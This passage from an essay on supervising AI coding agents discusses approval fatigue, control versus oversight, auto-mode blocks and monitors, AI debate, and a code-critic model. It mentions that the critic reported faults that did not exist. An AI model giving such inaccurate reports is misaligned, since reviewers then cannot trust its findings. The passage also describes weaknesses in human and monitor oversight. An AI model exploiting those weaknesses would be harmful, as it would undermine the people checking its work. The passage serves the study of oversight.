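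The tester study weakens the case for one kind of human control, since people who approved nearly everything did little to constrain the agent, but it does not refute the broader argument. The officers in 1980 could check other instruments and had a strong reason to doubt the alarm, while a programmer facing her sixtieth prompt has neither advantage. Mitchell and colleagues could reasonably answer that developers should limit what an agent can do, so that less depends on human attention.

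The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar practical conclusion, though they are much less alarmed about AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that control can come from methods used in other industries, such as fail-safes, circuit breakers and giving each program only the access it needs, and doesn't have to mean aligning a model perfectly or having a person approve everything it does. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes would have serious consequences, because badly controlled systems make poor business sense. Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing changes to live systems fits that expectation. Auto mode's move from preview to default in five months fits it less well, as does the fact that some users had switched off the checks before there was a monitor to replace them.

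David Manheim and Aidan Homewood argued in 2025 that discussions of AI supervision confuse control with oversight. They define *control* as preventing a failure beforehand or as it happens. *Oversight* includes setting policy and examining what happened afterwards, and it can prevent harm only if someone also has control. In their terms, auto mode's blocks and Control Room are control, and the incident logs are part of oversight. The distinction explains why a 35-second stop and a good monitor cannot replace each other. They also want organisations to ask whether meaningful supervision is possible at all in a given use. Bainbridge answered that question in 1983 by saying that some processes should not exist.

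Other researchers hope to make supervision possible by giving people AI assistants. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that judging an argument is easier than working out the answer. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested a simpler version, a model trained to criticise computer code. It found more faults than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model found about as many faults as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

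That is a better result than a second reader gained from early computer-aided detection, and it suggests that people can still contribute when an assistant shows them exactly what to check. The assistant helps less with faults it doesn't mention. Reviewers may relax and miss these, just as radiologists missed cancers the software had not marked. A developer can test for this by planting faults that the assistant is known to miss and counting how many of them reviewers find.
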